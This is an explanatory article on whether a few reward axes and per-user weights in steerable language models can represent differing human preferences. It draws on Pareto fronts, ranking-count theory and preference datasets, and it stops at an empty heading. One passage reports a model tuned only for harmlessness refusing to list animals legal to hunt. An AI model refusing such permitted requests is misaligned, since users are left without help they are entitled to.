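# Do a few reward dimensions capture what different people want from language models?

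## Reward axes, weights and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it using human judgments about its answers. This second stage, called preference training, shapes much of an assistant's manner, including how long its answers are, how readily it refuses requests, and how warm it sounds.

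People disagree about what makes a good answer, so since about 2023 researchers have built steerable models, whose answers shift along a few scored qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, verbosity or humor. A short list of numbers represents each user, one for how much that user cares about each quality. This scheme takes few resources and is easy to understand, but it assumes that a few such qualities capture what different users want.

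### How preference training scores a response

In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees a request and two or more candidate responses, and marks the one they prefer. Developers use a large collection of these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a request x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Fitting adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

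A rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers with the choices. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, write the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ as

P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. After building the reward model, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well. They also penalize it for moving far from its starting point, because pursuing reward without limit makes a model worse, as *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes.

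A single reward has to serve people with different preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Training on the pooled choices favors directness, so the 40% get a model that suits them poorly whenever the two styles differ.

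Multi-objective methods replace the single reward with several. Each scores one quality of a response, called a **reward axis**, which a steerable model can trade against others. *MetaAligner* (2024) writes a response's scores as a list with one entry per axis, and notes that most work defines each entry with the Bradley–Terry rule, the same rule that defines the single reward. People (or a program) now judge which response is more helpful, or more harmless, rather than which is better overall.

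These scorers can be modest. Shi and colleagues used three ready-made ones from a public repository. Two of them, for helpfulness and harmlessness, build on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the third is named "humor-no-humor". On such an axis, "helpfulness" means whatever the scorer returns. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) rescored responses from several steerable models with reward models that had not been used in training. Their own method kept its lead, but the results of an older one, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. They conclude that the older method had fitted the particular scorers rather than the qualities those scorers were meant to measure.

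### From a weight vector to a point on a front

A **weight vector** represents how much one user cares about each reward axis. By convention, the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) on helpfulness and humor, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four points of humor.

No model is best on every axis. One model *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every axis and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the **preference front**, usually called the Pareto front in the technical literature. These are the best available trade-offs, where a gain on one axis means a loss on another. A weight vector selects the model on the front with the highest weighted sum of scores. Some fronts include models that no weight vector would select, which limits what fixed weights can express.

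The plainest way to build such a front is to train a separate model for each weight vector, which is expensive. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues on two axes, eleven weight vectors took eleven training runs and about 102 hours on a graphics processor. Cheaper methods soon followed:

- *Rewarded Soups*, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, trains one model per axis and then averages the models' internal parameters in the proportions that the weight vector gives. It took about 19 hours in the same comparison.
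- *Multi-objective decoding*, the method of Shi and colleagues, also trains one model per axis but leaves the models separate. At each step of writing, it combines their predictions for the next piece of text, again in proportion to the weights.
- The newest methods train one model and write the weights into the request. Lee and colleagues put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, and their training needed about 9 hours.

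Lee and colleagues also show how one of their models answers a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. They give its replies at three points on the front between helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice on local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

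Shi and colleagues published a front over three axes, helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, with scores at thirteen weight vectors. The underlying model was Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Eight of the thirteen settings show its shape:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Humor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
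| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.65 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.09 | 0.48 | 1.55 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

Putting more weight on an axis generally raises the model's score on it, but the three axes are not independent. Helpfulness conflicts with both harmlessness and humor, while harmlessness and humor are fairly compatible. The model that Shi and colleagues tuned for harmlessness alone scores 0.61 on humor, against −0.44 for the one they tuned for helpfulness alone.

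A published front also shows only the best trade-offs that one method has reached. With equal weights, multi-objective decoding beat Rewarded Soups by 12.8% on the weighted score, but Rewarded Soups scored higher in three of the ten mixed settings. Automatic scorers did all the grading, so the table is good evidence that the model's output changes along the three dimensions they measure, but no evidence that a person with weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would like the third row best.

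OpenAI announced four similar controls for ChatGPT on 19 December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, names them as Warm, Enthusiastic, Headers & Lists, and Emojis. A user can turn each one up or down, and the setting applies to new chats. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warmer reply opens with encouragement. The less warm one lists company research, practiced answers and relevant examples in a neutral tone, and OpenAI specifies that the length and completeness should stay the same. All four controls concern style rather than helpfulness or harmlessness. OpenAI describes them by their effect on the reply, so they might not use reward axes at all. Like the research methods, they rest on the idea that a few sliders can represent a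 user's taste.

### The fixed-weight model

The assumption behind the sliders has a simple mathematical form. Let rₖ(x, y) be the score of response y to request x on axis k, and let wᵢₖ be the weight that user i puts on that axis. The **fixed-weight model** gives the value of the response to that user as

uᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(x, y)

The sum runs over all the axes. The weights depend on the user i but not on the request x, so a user's weights are the same for a poem as for a tax calculation. Only the scores depend on the request.

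A logistic rule, which is the Bradley–Terry rule again with u in place of r, turns a difference in value into a probability of choice:

P(user i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ(x, A) − uᵢ(x, B))))

Suppose response A scores 7 on helpfulness and 2 on humor, and response B scores 5 and 6. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) values A at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0 and B at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. The difference of 0.8 gives a 69% chance that this user chooses A. A user with weights (0.3, 0.7) values A at 3.5 and B at 5.7, and chooses A about 10% of the time. The two users disagree because they weight the same scores differently.

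In the example, A leads B by 2 on helpfulness and trails it by 4 on humor, so the two responses tie for a user whose helpfulness weight is two thirds. A user with a weight of 0.70 chooses A 55% of the time, and a user with a weight of 0.95 chooses it 85% of the time. A single choice between A and B is therefore weak evidence about a person's weights.

The weights have meaning only relative to the scales of the axes. If the humor scorer ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, A and B would score 20 and 60 on it, and the user with weights (0.8, 0.2) would now prefer B. Agnihotri and colleagues raise this sort of difficulty when they ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply, and they add that users seldom express their wishes as weights.

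### Four claims that can fail separately

"A few dimensions capture what people want" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four.

1. *A few axes explain what people share.* Most people prefer some responses to others for similar reasons, and scores on a few axes account for those common preferences.
2. *A few axes explain how people differ.* When two people disagree about a pair of responses, different weights on a few axes account for the disagreement.
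3. *The axes on offer are the right ones.* The qualities that a particular model can trade, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, are the ones along which preferences actually run.
4. *A person's weights stay the same across requests.* Someone who gives humor a weight of 0.3 does so for a birthday toast and for a letter to a landlord alike.

Reward axes can explain people's agreement without explaining their disagreement, and the two are easy to confuse. If nearly everybody wants correct answers and wants them equally, a correctness axis would predict a large share of all choices but none of the disagreements, which might come from dozens of small differences in taste. The reverse can also happen. If half of all users like emojis and half dislike them equally, an emoji axis contributes nothing to the average preference but a lot to the differences between users.

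Even if a few axes are enough, a model may use the wrong ones. Suppose people differ in how much detail, bluntness and deference to authority they want, but the model only lets them weight helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. No setting of those weights would serve them well, although weights on the other three axes would. Even with the right axes, a person may want different weights for each kind of task.

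There is no agreed number for "few", but published fronts usually have two or three axes. Shi and colleagues defend using one model per axis by observing that, in practice, the objectives are easy to list and often number fewer than five, whereas the variety among users has no bound. The claim to be tested is that a handful of axes is enough for any number of people.

### Five sources of variation

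Testing these claims requires knowing where variation in people's judgments can come from, so it helps to split each user's weight on each axis into two parts, wᵢₖ = w̄ₖ + dᵢₖ. The **shared direction**, w̄, is the average over all users, and the **per-user deviation**, d, is each user's difference from it. The two users in the example above have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so their shared direction is (0.55, 0.45) and each deviates from it by 0.25 on each axis. A model that uses only the shared direction scores A at 4.75 and B at 5.45, so it predicts that both users prefer B, which is wrong for the first user.

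Weights are only part of the story. A judgment can vary for five reasons:

| Source | Illustration | Where the fixed-weight model puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | Nearly everyone prefers the answer without the arithmetic mistake | In the shared direction, as far as the axes cover it |
| Personal weights on the axes | One user cares far more about humor than another | In the per-user deviation |
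| Personal wants off the axes | One user dislikes flattery, and no axis scores flattery | Nowhere |
| Effects of the request | The same user wants jokes in a toast and none in a complaint | Nowhere, if the wanted mixture itself changes |
| Noise | The same user, shown the same pair a week later, picks the other response | In the randomness of the logistic rule |

The **residual variance** is the variation in choices that the weights do not explain, and it combines missing axes, effects of the request and noise. Suppose the user with weights (0.8, 0.2) chooses B. The fixed-weight model gives that choice a probability of 31%, so it may be chance. Or B may be shorter, and the user may like short answers, which no axis measures. Or the request may have been for a toast, and this user wants humor in toasts. One choice cannot distinguish these explanations. Showing the same person the same pair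 repeatedly gives an estimate of noise. Giving one person many requests of several kinds can reveal weights that change with the task. A personal preference that no axis measures would appear as an error that recurs in one person's choices but not in another's.

The distinction matters most when a study finds that personal weights add little to prediction. People may really differ in only a few ways. They may differ in many ways that the axes, or the responses they were shown, could not reveal. Or their differences may be too small to distinguish from noise with the amount of data each person provides. The remedies are better weights, better axes and more data per person, respectively.

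Ratings of personalized responses are noisy. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately about the quality of such responses, and that reward models fitted to their ratings reach a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human judgment. Some of the annotators' disagreement may reflect taste rather than error. The paper argues that, ideally, the person a response is personalized for should judge it.

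### Who needs the answer, and who expects which one

Pluralistic alignment research tries to make models serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims: presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, steering faithfully toward a given perspective, and matching the distribution of opinion in a population. Steerable models pursue the second aim, and the *Roadmap* proposes tests that reward a model for reaching any trade-off between several objectives. It criticizes ordinary RLHF for fitting an average, which treats the variation between people as noise rather than signal.

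If a few reward axes capture what people want, serving a diverse public only requires finding a few weights for each user. If they do not, a model could pass every trade-off test on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor and still miss most of what its users disagree about. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, states that preference representations "determine what variation a system can access". A weight vector over three axes, for example, captures only variation along those three.

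*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) makes the strongest early claim. It proposes a way to train a front of models with less compute and says that this front "covers diverse human preferences". That coverage would be the reason to want a front, but the paper assumes it without measuring people's preferences.

More recent work also uses few dimensions but tries to learn them from data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks people for feedback in ordinary language and has language models condense their reasons into a set of named dimensions, each with a low and a high pole. The preference model can use only those dimensions, partly because each person supplies few comparisons and a model with few dimensions needs fewer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds each user's reward from a small set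 of basic preference patterns. A language model labelled these patterns afterwards, using names such as "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". In the paper's test of response selection, another language model decided which response suited a user, based on a profile of that user. The test is some evidence that such patterns are useful, but the users themselves did not confirm it.

Agnihotri and colleagues accept separate objectives but doubt the weighted sum, because they think conflicting objectives have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious way to merge them into one number. They propose maximizing one main objective while holding the others above a minimum. The choice of axes is also open to doubt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) found that in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, what participants said mattered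 to them revealed little about which concrete features raised their ratings.

Gârbacea's doubts go furthest, and they mainly concern whether weights are stable. Gârbacea argues that preferences vary with the task, the situation, and the user's expertise, values and culture, and that no static preference model can capture this variation. For example, a software engineer repairing live code wants a different explanation from a student meeting the same concept for the first time, and one person may want different answers when idly exploring a subject and when making a serious decision. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements, and it does count multidimensional rewards among the useful tools for uncovering structure in preferences.

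Some designers already take the request into account. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) proposes multi-objective alignment that adapts to the prompt. OpenAI does something similar by rule. Besides the four sliders, ChatGPT offers preset personalities such as Friendly, Candid and Efficient, but OpenAI explains that these don't apply to everything a user asks for. A user who selects Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs will get plain working code, without the conversational style.

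## Which preferences a fixed set of weights can express

Even if a person's weights stay the same for every request, which Gârbacea doubts, a weighted sum over a few axes can produce only some of the possible rankings of a set of responses, and simple counting gives the number.

### Counting the rankings

Four responses to one prompt might be scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and humor, with A scoring (10, 0), B (9, 4), C (6, 7) and D (0, 9). A user puts a weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on humor. At w = 1, only helpfulness counts, so the order is A, B, C, D. As w falls, the order changes only when two responses tie and then swap places. For example, A and B tie at w = 0.8, where both have a weighted score of 8.

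| Weight on helpfulness | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| above 0.80 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.64 to 0.80 | B, A, C, D |
| 0.50 to 0.64 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.47 to 0.50 | C, B, A, D |
| 0.36 to 0.47 | C, B, D, A |
| 0.25 to 0.36 | C, D, B, A |
| below 0.25 | D, C, B, A |

Four responses make six pairs, and each pair ties at no more than one value of w. As w increases, the ranking can therefore change at most six times, which allows at most seven of the 24 possible rankings. If one response beats another on both axes, that pair never ties, so the maximum is lower.

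Some methods also allow negative weights, so that a user can count humor against a response. With these **signed weights**, the weight vector can point in any direction around a circle, and only its direction affects the ranking. Each of the six pairs of responses ties in two opposite directions, and these twelve directions divide the circle into twelve arcs, each with its own ranking. In the example, the five additional rankings are the middle five rows of the table in reverse, which suit a user who dislikes both helpfulness and humor. No weights of either sign produce the other twelve possible orders, such as A, C, B, D.

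Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, solved the problem for any number of responses and signed axes. Cover's example was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. If Q(n, d) is the number of rankings that n responses allow on d axes, then

Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n Q(n, d−1)

To see why, we can treat the possible weight vectors as a space with d dimensions. The weights at which two responses tie form a flat surface, and these surfaces cut the space into regions, one for each ranking. A new response adds n surfaces, one for its ties with each existing response. Each new surface has d−1 dimensions, so the existing surfaces cut it into Q(n, d−1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. Two new surfaces never cross inside an old region, because wherever the new response ties with two existing responses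 A and B, A and B also tie with each other, so the crossing lies on an existing boundary.

The recurrence starts from Q(2, d) = 2, because two responses have two orders, and Q(n, 1) = 2, because a single axis allows only a ranking and its reverse. It gives Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 and Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, which matches the count of arcs. With three axes, Q(4, 3) = 6 + 3 × 6 = 24, so three signed axes allow every order of four responses.

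The restriction tightens quickly as the number of responses grows. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orders. Smith (2014) rediscovered Cover's result while studying how voters can rank candidates, and tabulated the signed counts below. The counts for non-negative weights come from a related table by Smith.

| Axes | Rankings of ten responses, signed weights | Share of all orders | Rankings, non-negative weights |
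|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% | 46 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% | 916 |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% | 73,639 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% | 3,265,920 |

These are upper limits on the variety of rankings. They do not show whether anybody holds the missing rankings, so it helps to look at particular tastes that a fixed set of weights cannot express.

### Someone who wants both qualities at once

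Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and humor, and a user can choose between an earnest answer at (1, 0), a joke at (0, 1) and a fairly helpful, fairly funny answer at (0.45, 0.45). With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer always has a weighted score of 0.45, while the better of the other two has at least 0.5. No such weights rank the balanced answer first, although a user who wants some help and some humor in the same reply would prefer it.

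On a graph of the two scores, the balanced answer lies below the straight line between the extremes. A preference front that curves inward like this is called concave. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, point out that a weighted sum selects only the endpoints of a concave front, and warn that such fronts may arise when developers train language models on several objectives. They also note that equal weights give responses at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) the same value, so a method that picks training examples by that value mixes lopsided answers with balanced ones.

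If the set of achievable scores is convex, meaning that it has no hollows, then each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights, as *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) explains. If the set is not convex, some points may be unreachable with any weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), a theoretical study of networks that learn several tasks at once, shows that a weighted sum can miss good trade-offs even in very simple two-layer networks.

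Choosing between answers at random seems to get around the problem. If a model picks the earnest answer or the joke at random, each half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced answer on both axes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example with options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where an even mixture of the first two averages (1.5, 1.5). When random mixing is allowed, the average scores a model can reach have no hollows. Published fronts plot such averages.

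The user who wants both qualities gets nothing from the mixture, because every reply scores 0 on one of them. If this user values a reply at its lower score, the mixture's average scores are worth 0.5, but each reply is worth 0, and the balanced answer is worth 0.45. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of the average outcome from the average of the outcomes' values. The first suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about overall throughput, and the second suits a patient who goes through a treatment once. The two always agree if value is a weighted sum, but can disagree otherwise. According to the 2014 survey, flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate however good the averages are.

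Other rules can express the missing preference with the same two axes. The Tchebycheff rule picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, it picks the balanced answer, which falls short by 0.55 on each axis, while each extreme falls short by 1 on one axis. The rule can pick any point on a front of any shape, given the right weights. Gu and colleagues instead draw a ray from the ideal point in a direction that depends on the user's weights, and train on the responses closest to the ray. In this example, equal weights give a ray that passes through the balanced answer at (0.45, 0.45). Their method beat five others on two alignment tasks, as scored by automatic reward models.

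A sagging Pareto front therefore shows a limit of the weighted sum, and a few axes could be enough despite it. Most steerable models still use the weighted sum or interpolate between models trained on separate objectives, and *SURF* (2026) mentions the practical appeal of both.

### Someone who wants a medium length

Even when length is the only dimension, no weight on it can express a preference for medium-length replies. If a user prefers a 300-word reply to replies of 100 and 900 words, a positive weight still ranks the 900-word reply first, and a negative weight ranks the 100-word reply first.

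The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for tastes like this, in which each person has an **ideal point** and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. If the ideal length is a and a reply has length ℓ, its value is

−(ℓ − a)² = 2aℓ − ℓ² − a²

The term a² is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of length and squared length, with weights 2a and −1. For an ideal of 300 words, counted in hundreds, the three replies score 5, 9 and −27, so the 300-word reply ranks first. The fixed-weight model can therefore express a preference for medium-length replies if we add squared length as an axis and allow it a negative weight.

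Cover proves more generally that ranking responses by their distance from a point in a space of d axes is equivalent to ranking them by signed weights on d + 1 axes, where the additional axis is the sum of the squared scores. One additional axis is enough as long as every user is equally sensitive to departures from their preferred level of every quality. If some users are strict about length and flexible about humor, and others the reverse, each quality needs its own squared axis.

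An ideal length allows up to seven rankings of four replies, the same number as two non-negative weights. With an ideal length, a reply's value is 2aℓ − ℓ², which is a straight line when plotted against a. With two weights, its value is a straight line when plotted against w. Four lines cross at most six times, so they produce at most seven rankings. The same equivalence holds in higher dimensions, so Smith's table of distance rankings also supplies the last column of the table above.

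*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies Coombs's model to preferences about language-model responses. It learns a space in which distance predicts choice, and it places each user's ideal point at a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1, so an ideal point always lies among the prototypes. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because they think axes that a designer picks in advance can't capture the complexity of human preference.

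A model can also take target levels instead of weights. SteerLM, a model from 2023, accepts an instruction such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, so a user who prefers a moderate level of some attribute could ask for it directly. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that users can request impossible combinations of levels. They doubt that any model can write a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words, and they expect SteerLM to give uncontrolled responses when it can't meet a target.

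### Two people with opposite tastes

The weights are usually non-negative, so they cannot express a dislike. The lowest weight, zero, only means that a user is indifferent to a quality. This matters most for qualities such as length and humor, which some people enjoy and others find irritating.

Verbosity most clearly shows why some users need a negative weight. Suppose one reply scores 4 on helpfulness and 4 on verbosity, and a shorter one scores 3 and 1. The long reply scores higher on both, so every user with non-negative weights prefers it. Wang and colleagues instead represent a user as a direction, with weights of either sign whose squares add up to 1. A user at (0.8, −0.6) scores the long reply at 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 and the short one at 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and so prefers the short one. A user at (0.8, 0.6) scores them at 5.6 and 3.0, and prefers the long one. Wang and colleagues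 trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to follow such directions, and report that it controls the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity effectively. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes these two axes as the standard setting.

Non-negative weights can also express opposite tastes if the developer adds an opposite axis, for example one that scores brevity alongside one that scores length. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove that signed weights on one direction express exactly the same rewards as non-negative weights on that direction and its opposite. A model with non-negative weights therefore needs six axes to express the opposite tastes that a model with signed weights can express with three.

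Even when weights can be negative, some responses can never rank first or last. Cover gives the example of a point inside the triangle formed by three others. If we add a bad answer at (0, 0) to the earnest answer, the joke and the balanced answer, the balanced answer lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

### Why enough axes fit anything

Adding an axis can fix each of these failures, but axes can be added indefinitely. Cover shows that n − 1 axes, with weights of either sign, allow every possible order of n responses in general position. Nine axes can therefore fit any ranking of ten responses, even a random one. A designer could even give each person in a dataset a private axis that records that person's ratings. Putting a weight of 1 on that axis and 0 on the others would reproduce the person's choices perfectly, but it would predict nothing about responses the person has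 not yet rated.

The claim that a few axes capture preferences is meaningful only when the axes are few and the test uses new choices. It is a strong claim because one set of weights must cover many prompts. If someone answers 20 pairwise comparisons, each on a different prompt, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers. On two signed axes, each comparison ties in two opposite directions, so the comparisons divide the circle of weight vectors into at most 40 arcs, and the model can reproduce at most 40 patterns. On three axes, a formula that Cover quotes from older work gives a maximum of 382. If the weights could change with each request, most of this restriction would disappear and the claim would be much weaker.

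Fitting is also too easy a test when the choices are noisy. If a signed weight vector agrees with only 8 of the 20 answers, reversing its signs gives one that agrees with 12, so some weights will match at least half of the answers even if the person chose at random. Held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the fitting data that a model predicts correctly, removes this advantage because those comparisons were not used to choose the weights.

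### When differences between users reveal the axes

Developers can learn the axes from people's choices instead of naming them in advance. Eldagla and colleagues observe that individual axes are not identifiable when weights can be negative, meaning that different sets of axes fit the same choices equally well. For example, a user who values a reply at 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity also values it at 1.4 × helpfulness − 0.6 × (helpfulness + verbosity). The second expression replaces the verbosity axis with helpfulness + verbosity but predicts the same choices. Choice data can at best identify each person's overall reward and the space that the axes span.

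Whether users' choices can reveal errors in the learned scores depends on how much their weights differ. Suppose every user weights helpfulness and humor at (0.5, 0.5), and a learner scores some reply one point too low on helpfulness and one point too high on humor. The errors cancel for every user, so no one's choices reveal them. For a user with weights of (0.8, 0.2), the learner would undervalue the reply by 0.6 points, and that user's choices would reveal the error.

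Kang (2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Each response has hidden scores that all users share, and each user puts their own weight on every score. A learner sees one user and one prompt at a time, offers a few responses, observes the choice, and refits both the scores and the weights. Its regret on a round is how much worse its top recommendation is for that user than the user's true favorite. Kang asks when total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are, which would mean that the learner eventually stops making significant mistakes.

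Kang proves that a simple learner has bounded regret if users are diverse enough, and that otherwise the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. To define this diversity, consider any model that has nearly the right weights but still recommends a worse response to some users. Let g be the error in its hidden scores for a response and λ a user's true weights, so that λ · g is the error in the response's value for that user. Users are diverse enough if the average of (λ · g)² over users, prompts and responses stays above some positive number for all such models. In other words, an error that changes recommendations must show up in the rewards of at least some users. It is sufficient that the users' weights span every hidden direction, as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) do in two dimensions.

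The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The fixed-weight model holds for every user, with the hidden scores as its axes, and choices follow the logistic rule or its extension to more than two options.
- The set of users is finite, and the true model is among those that the learner considers.
- The possible scores and weights form a bounded, closed set, and rewards vary smoothly from one response to a similar one.
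- Each user's favorite response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

The margin requirement is hard to meet for text, because a slight rewording can produce another reply that is almost as good. Kang defends it by arguing that people's judgments about near-ties are unreliable anyway.

It is unclear whether the theorem needs its diversity condition. Kang also proves that a learner's errors shrink exponentially with the amount of data when it learns from a fixed log of past choices. That proof uses the boundedness and margin assumptions but no separate diversity condition. This is probably because a wrong model with nearly the right weights can change a user's predicted favorite only by noticeably changing that user's predicted rewards, and the user's own choices would then reveal the error. If so, the diversity condition may follow from the other assumptions. Diversity would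 still matter for a new user whose weights differ from everyone else's, but the theorem covers regret only for users in the set.

Kang's simulations illustrate the result with ten artificial users and ten hidden scores. In one run, the learner's last mistake came after 102,781 rounds, or about 10,000 choices per user. Eldagla and colleagues analyzed two datasets of human choices, and in the one with more data per person, the median person made 225 comparisons. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that a fixed-weight model describes people, so they provide evidence about how to learn such a model but not that one exists.

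### The defense of a restricted model

A restriction does harm only if real preferences violate it. Two signed axes allow only 90 of the 3,628,800 ways to order ten responses, but nobody would hold most of the excluded orders, such as one that puts a confused answer above a clear one and a very similar confused answer below both. If people mostly agree about quality and differ in how much they enjoy detail, 90 rankings may be plenty. Wang and colleagues defend the weighted sum similarly, arguing that trying all the combinations covers "a significant area of the Pareto front". A restricted model also needs fewer choices from each person.

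The defense is reasonable and can be tested, because a few well-chosen comparisons can contradict the model. Someone who picks the answer at (0.45, 0.45) over the one at (1, 0) must have a weight below 0.45 on the first axis. If the same person also picks it over the one at (0, 1), that weight must be above 0.55. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions, so a person who makes both choices repeatedly, rather than once by chance, does not fit the model. Likewise, no fixed weight on length fits a person who prefers 300 words to both 100 and 900 when the replies are otherwise equal. These tests require that people see the middle option, and a dataset that offers only the extremes would make a fixed-weight model look better than it is.

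## How the responses offered to people limit what their choices show

People can choose only among the responses they are shown. If those responses all satisfy a preference equally well, or all fail to satisfy it, people's choices won't reveal that preference. A study may therefore find few dimensions in people's choices because the responses differed in few ways, not because people want similar things.

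Studying differences between people also requires knowing who made each choice, which many datasets don't record. The AI company Anthropic released HH, a widely used collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, in 2022. It contains 169,352 comparisons but doesn't link them to individuals. PRISM and Community Alignment, two large public datasets, link each choice to the person who made it.

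### Two datasets that record who chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they want from a language model. Most then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, but two had to be about the participant's values and two about a controversial subject.

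Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn.

Two features of this design narrow the range of responses. Kirk and colleagues told every model to stay within 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. As a result, PRISM can show little about preferences for verbosity, one of the most common axes in steerable models. People whose ideal replies have 300 and 900 words would both tend to prefer a 50-word reply to a 20-word one. After the opening turn, both answers also come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these answers are more alike in style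 and content than answers from different models, and that their scores are closer.

Participants still disagreed. In the sample that represents the United States, the model that people chose most often won only 45% of the opening turns it appeared in. People also disagreed when their questions were nearly the same, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. Surface features such as length, formatting and whether the model refused the request explained only 6% of the variance in scores. The other 94% is a mix of the content of the answers, personal taste and noise, which are hard to separate because participants wrote their own prompts and usually nobody else rated the same answers.

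*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with more data per person and many shared prompts. A data-labeling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose the best of four responses, first to prompts the researchers supplied and then to their own. Zhang and colleagues reported almost 200,000 comparisons in July 2025. A second round of collection that autumn raised the total to 233,319, the figure in the paper's ICLR 2026 version.

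| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Source of the responses | 21 models in the opening turn, then one of them | One model, mostly under instructions to vary its answers |
| Prompts with at least ten judges | None | 2,582 |

Researchers have used both datasets to identify the features that people reward, and PRISM's survey also lets them compare people's ratings with their stated priorities. How much the responses varied limits what these analyses can find.

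### Range restriction

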